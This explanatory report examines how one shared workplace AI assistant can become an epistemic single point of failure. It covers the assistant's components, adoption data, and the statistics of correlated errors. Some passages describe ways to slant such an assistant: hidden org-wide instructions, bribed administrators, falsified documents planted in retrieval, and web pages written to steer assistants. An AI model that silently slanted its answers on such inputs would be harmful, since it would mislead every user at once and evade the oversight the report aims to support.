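# A single shared AI assistant as an epistemic single point of failure in an organization

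## What is an epistemic single point of failure?

A shared assistant is one AI system, with common settings and sources, that many employees of an organization use for research and drafting. Suppose a manufacturer's forty purchasing analysts all use one to research suppliers. One supplier, a foundry that casts pump housings, is in trouble. It has shipped late three times this year, its bank is suing it, and two senior engineers have left. Until the autumn, the assistant's answers put all of this near the top. Now every sentence in the answers is still true, but the late shipments appear as "minor delays", the lawsuit comes in the last paragraph or not at all, and the departures are missing.

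Nobody at the firm has an obvious reason to check. One analyst extends the foundry's contract by two years, another raises the limit on advance payments, and a third drops the backup supplier to save money. When they compare notes, they are reassured to find that they agree, even though all three relied on the same source.

The case is invented, but it illustrates the worry that an assistant in this position becomes an epistemic single point of failure. "Epistemic" means related to knowledge and belief.

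### Outages and slanted answers

The term "single point of failure" comes from engineering. *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), a US Department of Defense standard for finding weak spots in military equipment, defines a "single failure point" as the failure of an item that would bring down the whole system and that neither redundancy nor an alternative operating procedure makes up for. A pump with a working spare is therefore not a single point of failure. Likewise, an assistant that everyone uses is not one if the analysts also read the foundry's accounts, or if somebody visits the foundry twice a year.

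The standard explicitly excludes software, so applying it to an assistant is an analogy. The analogy holds as long as the system that fails is clearly identified. Here, that system is the firm's judgment about its suppliers, which can fail even when the software runs perfectly.

People who call AI a single point of failure usually mean the simpler problem of an outage. In Virtualization Review's *AI Can Be a Single Point of Failure for Lean SMB Teams*, the analyst Greg Schulz warns small IT departments against replacing staff with an AI tool, since the remaining people may be unable to cope when the tool goes down. Everyone notices an outage, because the screen shows an error, and people find another way to do the job. But the article also tells teams to plan for an assistant that is "wrong, compromised or unavailable", and a wrong or compromised assistant may produce no error message.

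Computer scientists have more exact words for the difference. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), separate a halt failure, in which the service stops, from a content failure, in which the service delivers wrong information. A failure is "signaled" if some mechanism detects it and warns the user, and "consistent" if all users perceive the same incorrect service. The foundry case is an unsignaled content failure, and a consistent one if all forty analysts get the same slant. Consistency makes it harder to catch from inside. If half the analysts still received the old answers, somebody would probably spot the mismatch over lunch. (Avižienis and colleagues use "outage" for any period of incorrect service, wrong answers included. The everyday sense, a service that has stopped, is more useful for this topic.)

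An epistemic failure, then, is one in which the assistant keeps working but leads its users to false or slanted beliefs. Users may still be able to detect it. The Department of Defense reserves the term "undetectable failure" for cases where the operator has no means of finding out. Here, an analyst could find out quickly by looking up the court filings, but nothing in the service prompts anyone to look.

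It can also be hard to decide what counts as slanted. Avižienis and colleagues concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable", and slant is a good example, because someone has to judge what a fair summary of the foundry's record would have been. A workable test is what a careful analyst would conclude from the same documents. But careful analysts disagree about how much three late shipments matter, and a slant within the range of their disagreement can go unnoticed for a long time.

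### The parts of an assistant and who controls them

An answer about the foundry passes through several components controlled by different people, and a slant can enter at any of them. Microsoft describes roughly this sequence for its workplace assistant, Copilot: an app takes the question, software adds relevant material to it, a language model writes a response, more software checks and amends it, and the app displays it.

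The analyst starts at an access portal. Copilot Chat's portal may be a web page, a separate app, or a panel inside Teams or Outlook, but Microsoft sends questions from all of them to the same coordinating program. Asking again in a different window therefore doesn't give the analyst a second opinion. The vendor builds the portal, and the employer decides who may use it. For example, Anthropic lets administrators of its government product switch off whole applications.

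The system prompt comes next. It contains the standing instructions that tell the model how to behave in every conversation, and the vendor and employer can both write some of it. According to Anthropic's *Set organization instructions*, the owners of a company account can enter up to 3,000 characters of instructions that accompany every message sent by anyone in the organization. These take precedence over any instructions an individual employee has set, and only owners can view or edit them. A change may take up to an hour to take effect. An owner could therefore add a sentence such as "do not dwell on minor delivery problems at approved suppliers", and it could reach all forty analysts within an hour without any of them being able to read it. The instructions guide the model but don't strictly bind it, and they cannot switch off the vendor's safety rules.

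In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI pledges never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in products it runs itself, such as ChatGPT. The pledge does not cover the instructions other companies write when they build assistants on OpenAI's models.

Colleagues can also add instructions. Anthropic offers "skills", which are folders of instructions, scripts and resources that the assistant loads when a task calls for them. A skill uploaded by an account owner appears in every employee's list, switched on by default. An ordinary employee's skill can also enter the organization's library, and the employer chooses whether it must be reviewed first. If one analyst with an unusual view of what counts as serious writes a supplier-review skill, it could become the template for the other thirty-nine.

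Assistant memory holds notes from earlier conversations for use in later ones. Microsoft keeps Copilot's memory in a hidden folder in each user's mailbox. Administrators can turn the feature off, and they can search and delete most of what it holds, but they cannot restrict what kind of information goes in, and the audit log does not record memory actions. However, each user's memory is separate, so a misleading note about the foundry skews only one analyst's answers. Pooled memory would remove that protection. OpenAI gives administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise a separate control for "shared memory", and a false note that many people's conversations drew on would affect all of those conversations, much like a line in the system prompt.

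Outsiders have the most direct access to the assistant through retrieval, the step that fetches documents for the model to use. Copilot can draw on an employee's emails, files, chats and meetings, on the open web, and on whatever the employee attaches. The employer controls permissions and, according to Microsoft, can turn web content off. But the foundry writes some of those emails, and anyone can write a web page. Old material is also a hazard, since an assistant that works from last year's supplier review will give an out-of-date answer. Permissions have an accidental benefit, because two analysts with access to different files may get different answers and wonder why.

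All this material goes to the base model, the underlying trained language model, which usually comes from an outside company. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains the models, developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within both. An employer can often choose among models, but the vendor decides which ones are available and when they change. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), for example, a single entry for October 26 announces a new model and an end to the creation of new custom assistants for affected business customers. The vendor's control is also imperfect, as OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach a model to behave in ways that depart from the company's published intentions.

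The last step is displaying the answer. Before the analyst sees it, Copilot's software may fetch more documents and run checks for safety, security, compliance and privacy. A calmly worded answer that leaves out a lawsuit would probably pass all of these checks. The analyst has no control over the process until the answer appears, and can then decide whether to open the citations.

### Tampering, drift and bias from the start

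A slant at any of these points may come from tampering, drift, or a bias present from the start. Tampering is a deliberate, unauthorized change to part of the assistant that alters its output. The foundry's sales director might bribe an administrator to edit the system prompt, or add a falsified report to the document store. Drift is change over time without intent to mislead. The vendor might replace the base model with one that writes shorter answers and drops the caveats, or the stored supplier reviews might go out of date. A bias present from the start involves no change. The base model the employer bought might always have rated long-established firms too favorably.

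These categories roughly follow two of the distinctions that Avižienis and colleagues draw, between malicious and nonmalicious faults and between faults that arise in development and faults that arise in use. The boundaries between the categories are not sharp. An administrator who writes "keep it positive" to cheer people up acts deliberately and with authority and still damages the answers, but this counts as drift because the aim was not to mislead. A foundry that fills the web with flattering articles about itself is doing ordinary publicity, but this begins to count as tampering when it writes them to steer AI assistants.

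A fault's history determines which checks can detect it. Comparing this month's answers with last month's can reveal tampering or drift, but a bias present in both months shows up only against an outside standard, such as a report by someone who never used the assistant. A comparison can also miss a fault that lies dormant until a particular input activates it. For example, a change that affects only questions about one foundry will not appear in a test that covers only other firms.

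### One organization or a whole market

A related concern is monoculture, in which many decisions depend on the same model or algorithm. Either problem can exist without the other, though people often confuse them. If the manufacturer is the only firm in its industry with a particular system prompt and document store, a slant in either affects only that company. The foundry's bank, its other customers and the manufacturer's auditors still see the lawsuit clearly, and one of them may mention it. If the slant is in a base model that the bank and the auditors also use, those outside checks may share the fault.

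The number of AI models an organization uses is a poor guide to whether it has an epistemic single point of failure. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) uses the term "epistemic fault domain" for a set of AI systems that a single piece of bad evidence can mislead together, and notes that different models share a fault domain when they work from the same corrupted documents or tools. A manufacturer would gain little protection from a second model that read the same doctored supplier file. Models from different vendors may also make similar mistakes even without shared bad evidence, a possibility that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tests on forecasting questions.

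### The claim as a chain

The claim that a shared assistant is an epistemic single point of failure has four links:

1. Most of the organization's research and drafting passes through one system.
2. That system can change without anyone noticing.
3. The change moves what people believe and decide.
4. Nothing downstream corrects the result.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which deals with much larger disasters, sets a similar standard. A claim that one action could start a cascade of failures should name the action, how the damage spreads, and the barriers that would have to fail. In the foundry case, the damage starts with the altered answers and spreads because analysts rely on them, and the barriers are the firm's other checks.

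The claim requires all four links to hold, so it is less likely to be true than any one of them. For example, if the links were independent and each had a 50% chance of holding, all four would hold about 6% of the time.

The premise that an organization relies on one system is false if its analysts use several tools in practice, or if they use the assistant to polish emails and get their facts elsewhere. Reliance depends on the share of judgments whose facts come through the assistant, which a count of licenses would not show.

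The assistant is unlikely to change unnoticed if someone regularly asks it the same questions and compares the answers, or if the employer stays on one tested version. Ordinary users would also notice any change that mattered if every slant large enough to matter were visible to them. An assistant that is biased from the start can also stay that way without anyone noticing.

The assistant's answers don't affect decisions if analysts already hold firm views about the foundry or discount what the assistant tells them. Even an analyst who comes to think the foundry slightly safer may sign the same contract.

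Correcting an error by the assistant takes only one effective check that does not draw on the assistant, such as a site visit or a finance director who reads court filings. Avižienis and colleagues remark that it is difficult, if not impossible, to build a system with no redundancy, and a company has many unplanned checks, such as an analyst whose cousin works at the foundry. A finance director who asks the same assistant to review the analysts' memo does not provide an independent check.

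The links probably also depend on one another. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that people who hand their reasoning to a language model lose some of the understanding they would need to oversee it. If so, heavier reliance also weakens correction, and the 6% in the illustration is too low. But Hila also allows that if outsourcing leaves the stock of reliable knowledge stagnant, people will have a new incentive to reason for themselves. The manufacturer might not have that incentive until the foundry had missed an important delivery.

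## How far do organizations rely on one assistant?

An AI assistant can't distort many judgments in a firm whose employees barely use it. Most American employees still don't use AI regularly at work. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a running survey of American employees, found that in August 2026, 16% used AI at work every day, 32% used it at least a few times a week, and 53% used it at least a few times a year.

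Daily AI use varied widely by industry, from 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services to between 8% and 17% in each of the seven other industries. At the rates in the lower group, between three and seven of the manufacturer's forty purchasing analysts would use AI every day. The true number is probably higher, because the industry averages include factory workers, and purchasing analysts do research for a living.

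Many people also use AI for tasks that have little to do with forming a judgment, such as polishing emails. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports Gallup's results for the second quarter of 2026, when 52% of employees used AI at all. Of those users, 51% used it for writing and editing and 49% for search or research. So roughly a quarter of American employees used AI for search or research at work, some of them very rarely.

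Gallup samples more carefully than the vendors and investors who publish most of the other figures. It recruits its panel at random and weights the results to match the population. But the answers are self-reported, and Gallup sells advice to employers who want their staff to use more AI. It also asks about AI in general, so its results can't be used to distinguish a firm where everyone uses the same assistant from one where everyone uses a different one.

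### The largest deployments

Figures for single assistants come mostly from the companies that sell them. In July 2026, Microsoft announced in *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* that Microsoft 365 Copilot had passed 30 million paid seats. That was double the 15 million that Foley (2026) reported in January in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*.

Copilot users are still a small share of Microsoft's customers. Copilot's 30 million seats in July are equal to a little over 6% of the 470 million paid Microsoft 365 seats that Redmond (2026) gives for October in *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*. The current share is probably higher. Microsoft gave no new Copilot seat count in October, but *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Copilot's daily users rose by nearly 50% in the quarter. The seat count also leaves out people who use the more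 basic Copilot Chat.

Some very large organizations have bought Copilot for nearly everyone. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats* (Law, 2026) lists NHS England, which is extending it to 505,000 clinicians and staff, the accounting firm EY with 400,000 employees, KPMG with more than 276,000, and the bank HSBC with 200,000 seats. The consulting firm McKinsey built its own assistant, Lilli, which searches the firm's internal knowledge and has since had a security breach. An in-house assistant like Lilli may fit the definition of a shared assistant better than Copilot, because its users draw on a common store of documents, while each Copilot user also draws on a private mailbox.

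According to Microsoft, the most common way to deploy AI is to "give everyone the same tool and let them figure it out". Microsoft criticizes this approach because it would like to sell those customers more specialized products, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how common the approach is. Deploying AI this way would give an organization a shared assistant.

An employee with a licensed seat may never open the assistant. Gallup found that 49% of employees worked for an organization that had brought in AI, while 32% used it regularly. Microsoft reports that new customers now reach what it calls high usage, with more than 80% of their users active in a given month, in days rather than months. Someone who asks for one meeting summary in a month presumably counts as active. Microsoft also reports that average weekly engagement with Copilot now matches Outlook and Teams. That is stronger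 evidence of habit, but people can open an assistant every day without asking it, for example, about a supplier.

The most relevant examples on Microsoft's list involve fewer people. The power management company Eaton has an AI agent that helps its experts review manufacturing quality reports, about 5,000 so far, by picking out likely causes, trends and "supplier insights". EY has an agent that negotiates small purchases with suppliers. It had supported just over 200 transactions by July, and EY expects 1,500 over the following year. In cases like these, one system is involved in a whole category of judgments, even if most of the company never uses it. Microsoft says both companies have people check the results.

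### GenAI.mil

The US Defense Department, now called the Department of War in official documents, is the best-documented case of a huge organization starting with a single model. James Mazol, a senior research official there, has said that when the Trump administration took office, only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI, on models Mazol called "homebrew."

On December 9, 2025, a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on Pentagon staff computers, with a link to GenAI.mil, a new portal that then offered only a government version of Google's Gemini. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that at least one senior army official wondered whether the pop-up was the work of a hacker. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez) reports that Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary,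 told all staff to log in immediately and said AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day".

All the armed services then adopted GenAI.mil as their preferred AI system for general use. According to a Department of War (2026) notice, the department began moving the data behind its policy search engine into the portal in late June 2026, starting with Gemini. Officers could now use the same assistant to look up regulations and draft memos.

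Gemini was the only model on GenAI.mil for almost nine months, until ChatGPT and Grok joined on August 31. *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (OpenAI, 2026) announced in February that ChatGPT was coming, and by June it was expected in early July, according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026). *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) attributes the continued absence of Anthropic's Claude, which was also part of the original plan, to a contract dispute. Anthropic wanted terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted no such restrictions. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in August a federal judge ruled that the department had acted illegally. An organization's choice of models can therefore depend on contract disputes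 unrelated to whether staff need a second opinion.

Reports of how many people use GenAI.mil contradict one another, mostly because they confuse total users with daily users. The Department of War's release *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* counted more than one million "unique users" two months after launch. OpenAI's February announcement described the platform as "used by 3 million" people, which is the size of the whole workforce. In June, Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, spoke of 1.5 million people "using AI every day". DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* reported this as the number of people using the platform, while Constantin's (2026) *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reported it as the number of daily users.

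The figure of 1.5 million daily users is hard to believe. In its notice later that month, the department said that just over 1.6 million people had ever used the portal and that they had entered tens of millions of prompts in its first six months. Even 99 million prompts would average only about 60 per person over that period. If 1.5 million people had each entered one prompt every working day, they would have produced about 30 million a month.

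In September, Mazol said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel "have used" the portal, and that about half a million use generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Half a million is about 17% of the workforce, almost the same as Gallup's figure for American employees in general, even though the head of the organization had ordered everyone to use AI daily nine months earlier.

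Mazol's total may have been out of date. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had given nearly the same number at the start of July. In the same week as Mazol's remarks, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a top official's claim that the number of weekly users was larger than Mazol's total. Perhaps usage jumped when ChatGPT and Grok arrived, or perhaps the official counted a person who opened all three models as three users.

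For most of 2026, GenAI.mil was a single assistant with a very large number of occasional users and a large minority of habitual ones. Among the habitual users, the first link in the chain may well have held for unclassified desk work. Michael gave the example of a recurring report to Congress. An employee loads the relevant papers into the portal and has it write the draft, which cuts the staff time from 200 hours to five. An employee who spent five hours on the report would be less likely to notice that the draft left out an awkward paper than one who spent 200.

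Since August 31, staff have been able to get what Lopez calls "a first, second and third opinion", but the department has not published how often they do. An official told Vincent that the department wants to avoid depending on one vendor. It can do that even if each employee picks a favorite model and never opens the others.

### Several vendors in one firm

Companies that pay for AI now commonly buy from more than one vendor. Okta (2026), which sells sign-in software for workplace applications, examined anonymized sign-on records from more than 20,000 organizations. As of June 2026, most used more than one AI platform, and the share using a single provider had fallen 1.2 percentage points in a month.

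Okta's data come from log-ins, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. But Okta counted coding tools, meeting transcribers and design software as well as general assistants, so a company could appear to use several vendors because its programmers use one product and its designers another. Okta also treats Microsoft 365 as a single AI application, and a log-in may only mean that someone read their email. This problem also affects Okta's finding that Anthropic had less than a tenth as many monthly users as Microsoft 365.

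Okta's customers are probably also unusual, because companies buy a sign-on service when they have many applications to sign in to. Okta sells the "neutral identity layer" that its analysis recommends for firms with several AI vendors. However, its figures leave out companies that reach models through cloud providers, so some firms that appear to use one vendor may use more.

Spending records point the same way. Ramp, an American company that can see what its customers buy through its corporate cards and invoicing, reported in *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) that 52% of the businesses that use Anthropic or OpenAI use both. Ramp's earlier *Anthropic's breakout month* reported that 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid for OpenAI in January, but that figure leaves out businesses that paid only for OpenAI. In January, 19.5% of businesses paid for Anthropic, 35.9%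 paid for OpenAI, and 16% paid for both, so about 39% paid for at least one, and about 40% of that group paid for both. By the same measure, the overlap had risen to 52% by May.

Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, had offered two explanations for the January overlap. One was that firms were trying out a second vendor and would eventually settle on one, in which case the overlap should shrink, but it grew at least until May. The other was that different teams wanted different tools, so a firm might buy one company's model for its engineers and a rival's for its salespeople. If the second explanation is right, a firm can have two vendors while each team relies on one.

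Ramp's records have gaps too. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) notes that they track which firms pay for AI tools but not how much anyone uses them, and that they lean heavily toward US companies. Ramp warns that it undercounts Google because many firms get Gemini in a larger office package, and it presumably undercounts Copilot for the same reason. So more firms probably have several assistants available than Ramp's overlap suggests.

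In more recent data from Ramp (2026), covering over 85,000 firms, the median firm that pays for AI spent $15.70 per employee per month, while the top 1% spent a median of $9,567.53. A budget of $15.70 per employee probably wouldn't buy everyone a business subscription to even one assistant. Many of these firms must have bought licenses for only some staff, leaving the rest with free tools, whatever came with their office software, or no AI at all.

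The highest estimate of vendor variety comes from the investment firm a16z's survey of 100 senior executives at very large companies (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*). In the survey, 81% of the companies used three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year before. This count includes models a company was only testing and models inside products such as customer service bots, which employees doing research never see, so a company with three model families can easily have only one chat assistant. The survey also found that Copilot led among chat assistants in large companies, and that 65% of companies preferred to buy from their existing suppliers where they could. The sample was not random, and a16z discloses that it invests in OpenAI.

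Employees also use AI tools that their employer hasn't approved. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports that half of workers do so every month, a figure that seems to come from Ricoh, which sells office technology. The figure includes people who use such a tool only once a month. Still, an analyst who asks a personal chatbot about the foundry might hear about the lawsuit, and that use would not appear in the company's license records. This second source helps less if it runs on the same base model as the office assistant. Unapproved tools also create security problems, so an employer that cracks down on them may protect its data but also make its judgment more dependent on one source.

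### One assistant per employee, several models per portal

These vendor counts don't show which assistant each employee uses. Suppose the manufacturer gives Copilot to its office staff, buys Claude for its engineers and gets Gemini with a software package that the marketing team uses. Okta, Ramp and a16z would all correctly describe it as a company with several AI vendors, but all forty purchasing analysts would still be reading about the foundry in Copilot. For the first link, the relevant group is the people whose judgments should check one another, which here means the analysts and whoever approves their contracts. The engineers' use of Claude doesn't help unless an engineer has a say in choosing suppliers.

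One assistant can also run on several models. According to Millward, 90% of Copilot queries now go through an "auto mode", in which software picks a model for each task based on quality, speed and cost. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, presents this as a way to keep customers from getting stuck with one model. It could also limit how many answers are affected by a fault in any single base model. But if the software sends similar questions to the same model, forty analysts asking about supplier risk will mostly get the same one. They would also still share the company's instructions and documents, and auto mode adds the selection software to what they share. How much a mixture of models helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

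### Companies that build AI

AI developers probably rely on one assistant more than any other organizations do. Their staff have strong reasons to use the company's own models, because sending confidential plans to a competitor's system would be unwise and daily use exposes faults before customers find them. The developer also controls every component, from the base model to the app. If staff use a model before its release, no outside customers can notice a slant and complain.

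Microsoft, which develops some of its own models, is one example of how far this reliance can go. The core team behind Copilot Cowork, its tool for multi-step tasks, had three engineers at the start and nine when the product became generally available. Microsoft attributes this to AI agents, around which the team rebuilt its whole development process. Within six months of the project's start, half of the Fortune 500 were using Cowork. Nine people cannot read everything the agents produce as closely as a traditional team would, and any error they missed would have reached customers as well as colleagues. Microsoft's account is marketing, and it leaves out how the team checked the agents' work. A company that uses its own product may also still depend on another company's model. In tests that Microsoft ran in June, Cowork was running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

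Staff at a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI may use the current model to help build and evaluate the next one. A bias in the current model's judgments could then carry over into the next model and into the tests meant to catch that bias.

### The missing measurement

Nobody has published the share of an organization's judgments that pass through one system, which would settle whether the first link holds. Vendors publish what they can bill for or log. Microsoft can report that analysis featured in 49% of the tasks people gave Copilot Cowork during one week in July 2026, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the analysis at those users' companies was done elsewhere. Kantar, a market research firm, has a figure closer to the one needed. Its AI system for personnel questions resolved about 40% of them without human help by July, up from zero in February, and the target for the end of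 the year is 95%. That is a share of all the work of one kind, though the work includes tasks that call for little judgment, such as issuing employment letters.

An accurate company-wide average could still hide one department's dependence on the assistant. If the manufacturer had 1,000 employees and only the forty analysts used the assistant, adoption would be only 4%, even though every judgment about suppliers might depend on the assistant. The evidence from Eaton and Kantar fits this pattern. Daily use is low in most industries, so it seems unlikely that many whole organizations do most of their research through one assistant. Dependence on one system seems much more likely within a department or a type of task.

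An employer could estimate how much it relies on the assistant by sampling finished decisions, say fifty contract renewals, and tracing the important facts in each back to where the analyst first found them. This would be slow, and some cases would be ambiguous. For example, an analyst who read a court filing because the assistant cited it has used an independent source, but might never have opened the filing otherwise.

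## Why do shared errors not cancel out across employees?

Averaging people's judgments removes the part of their errors that varies from person to person, but leaves the part they share. In a department where everyone uses the same assistant, people still make up their own minds, so one analyst's excessive pessimism about a foundry may offset another's excessive optimism, but an error that both took from the assistant will remain in the average.

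Suppose the foundry has a 40% chance of missing a major delivery next year. One analyst puts the chance at 55% and another at 25%. Each is off by 15 points, but their average is correct. Errors rarely cancel exactly, but if they are independent, meaning that one person's error doesn't help predict anyone else's, the average tends to get closer to the truth as more people join. If each analyst's error has a standard deviation of 20 points (roughly the size of a typical error), the average of forty independent analysts has a standard deviation of about 3 points.

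### How correlation limits a crowd

Let s² be the variance of one person's error (the square of its standard deviation), r the correlation between any two people's errors, and n the number of people. The variance of the total of all n errors has two parts: ns² from the individuals, and n(n − 1)rs² from the pairs, because errors in the same direction pile up. Turning the total into an average divides its variance by n², which leaves:

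variance of the average = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Adding people shrinks (1 − r)/n toward zero but doesn't change r. If errors are independent, r is zero and the variance is s²/n, which keeps falling as the group grows, but if errors are positively correlated, the variance never falls below rs². *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) derives this formula for economic forecasters and proves that the pairs don't all need to be equally correlated. If s² and r are averages, the formula gives the average variance across all groups of a given size.

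The formula can also be turned into a head count. A group of m independent judges has an average with variance s²/m. Setting that equal to the variance above and solving for m gives the equivalent number of independent judges:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

However large the group, the number of independent judgments it is worth (m) cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between members' errors. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, describe such upper bounds as "remarkably low". At a correlation of 0.1, for example, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones (*Odds Law*, 2026). In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges was worth about 2.2 independent judges.

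The equivalent number describes how much an average varies, not how often a majority vote is right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) describes a group whose members all copy one common vote some of the time and vote independently otherwise. Suppose a thousand people, each right 70% of the time, all copy the common vote in a fifth of cases. Their votes correlate at 0.2, so by the formula they are equivalent to about five independent voters. A majority of five independent voters would be right about 84% of the time, but a majority of the thousand would be right about 94% of the time, because their majority is almost always right when they vote independently.

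Averaging people's judgments does not reduce a bias they all share in full, which makes it worse than a bias they share only in part. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) treats these two kinds of bias and random noise separately. In one of its examples, twelve evaluators have had such similar training that their individual biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging their scores cuts the random noise to 29% of one person's, but it reduces their bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would.

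### A thousand analysts

Suppose a thousand analysts at a much larger company each estimate the foundry's chance of missing a major delivery. Their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The standard deviation of their average is 20/√1000, or about 0.63 percentage points.

Now the assistant develops a bias and puts the risk at 30%, which is 10 points too low. The 70% of analysts who consult it give its figure half the weight in their own estimates, so each ends up 5 points lower than if the assistant had been accurate. A 5-point shift is hard to see in one analyst, whose estimates are often off by 20 points anyway. But the company's average falls by 3.5 points (70% of 5), which is over five times its standard error, so chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

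The result depends on how many people consult the assistant and how closely they follow it, both of which need to be measured in experiments. In the United States, 16% of employees use AI at work every day. If only that share consulted the assistant, the average would fall by 0.8 points, not much more than its standard error.

### Colleagues who already err together

The analysts' errors are also unlikely to be independent, because colleagues read the same trade press, have similar training and talk to one another. If their errors already correlate at 0.2, the average of a thousand analysts' estimates is only about as accurate as the average of five independent ones, with a standard deviation of about 9 points. Even somebody who knew the true risk could not tell from a 3.5-point gap that anything was wrong with the assistant.

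A slant that affected every supplier would eventually show up. If the analysts' shared errors varied independently from one supplier to the next, averaging over a hundred suppliers would reduce the standard deviation of the overall average to about 0.9 points, and a 3.5-point shift would stand out again. But averaging can't reveal a slant that affects only one foundry, because there aren't a hundred cases to compare.

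A correlation of 0.2 may be too low. Diebold and colleagues studied the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has had about forty participants since 1990. The forecasters' errors correlated at 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. At 0.80, forty forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first five to ten people. However, some of this shared error comes from unforeseeable events rather than shared mistakes, since nobody could have forecast the pandemic years in advance.

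Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model each expert's opinion as a weighted average of the available facts plus some random error. They find that agreement between experts depends most on how closely the facts are correlated with one another. Experts also agree more when they give the facts similar weights. In an earlier experiment they describe, thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine estimated the magazine's annual page sales from the same five facts. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.60, though the correlation between their errors may have been different, since accurate estimates also agree with one another. An assistant's summary can lead analysts to use the same facts and weight them similarly, because it determines which facts they see and how prominent each one is.

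Agreement is also easy to misread. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's publication, warns that ten similar experts may provide only as much information as two or three independent ones, and that their agreement can make a forecast look more certain than it is. In the thousand-analyst example, giving the assistant half the weight also halves the spread among the people who use it. A manager who treats a narrow spread as a sign of reliability would become more confident just as the average became biased.

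An employer that tried to measure this correlation would need a baseline. If all forty analysts misjudge the foundry, they may share a bad source, or the case may simply have been hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) found the same problem with AI models. Their apparent excess agreement shrank sharply once the analysis allowed for some questions being harder than others. But when all the models were similar, this method could misclassify a shared weakness as a hard question. The manufacturer could get a baseline by comparing the analysts with people who don't use the assistant.

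### When a more accurate tool makes a group worse off

Sharing a tool can do harm even when the tool works properly. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own recruiters, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or using a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

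If both firms use the algorithm, whichever hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. Its own recruiters would have independently assessed everyone left, including a strong candidate whom the algorithm had wrongly ranked near the bottom. That second opinion can be worth more than a small gain in accuracy. But each firm may still do better by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does, partly because it might hire first. A firm that hires first with a better ranking also tends to leave its rival with weaker candidates, and it has no incentive to take its rival's loss into account.

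Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that using the same hiring algorithm can leave both firms worse off. Their proof assumes that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice is still better on average than its second choice. It also assumes that the firm that hires second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, for any level of recruiter accuracy, there is an algorithm more accurate than the recruiters that both firms would rationally adopt, even though they would hire better people overall by relying on their recruiters.

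The loss can be small. It is about 4% in one example with three candidates, and in another with three firms, the average value of a hire falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. The effect disappears in one standard model of ranking errors, and an algorithm that is accurate enough improves the results even when everyone shares it. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that a small, steady loss would be hard to notice.

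*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that the damage is limited when firms freely choose their sources of advice. The total value of the people they hire is at least half of what the best possible set of choices would achieve, provided that, for any two candidates, each source is more likely than not to rank the better one higher. This guarantee weakens if the advice is systematically biased, and if the bias can be arbitrarily large, so can the loss.

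### The case against the critics

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper, so he is partly reassessing his own result.

The best-known objection to a shared hiring algorithm is that it locks the same people out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how firms rank applicants. If the top candidate takes one job, the next firm has to hire somebody else, so rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all. Another objection is that a single algorithm gives people a single target to game. But with many algorithms, an applicant can still pick one firm and game its algorithm.

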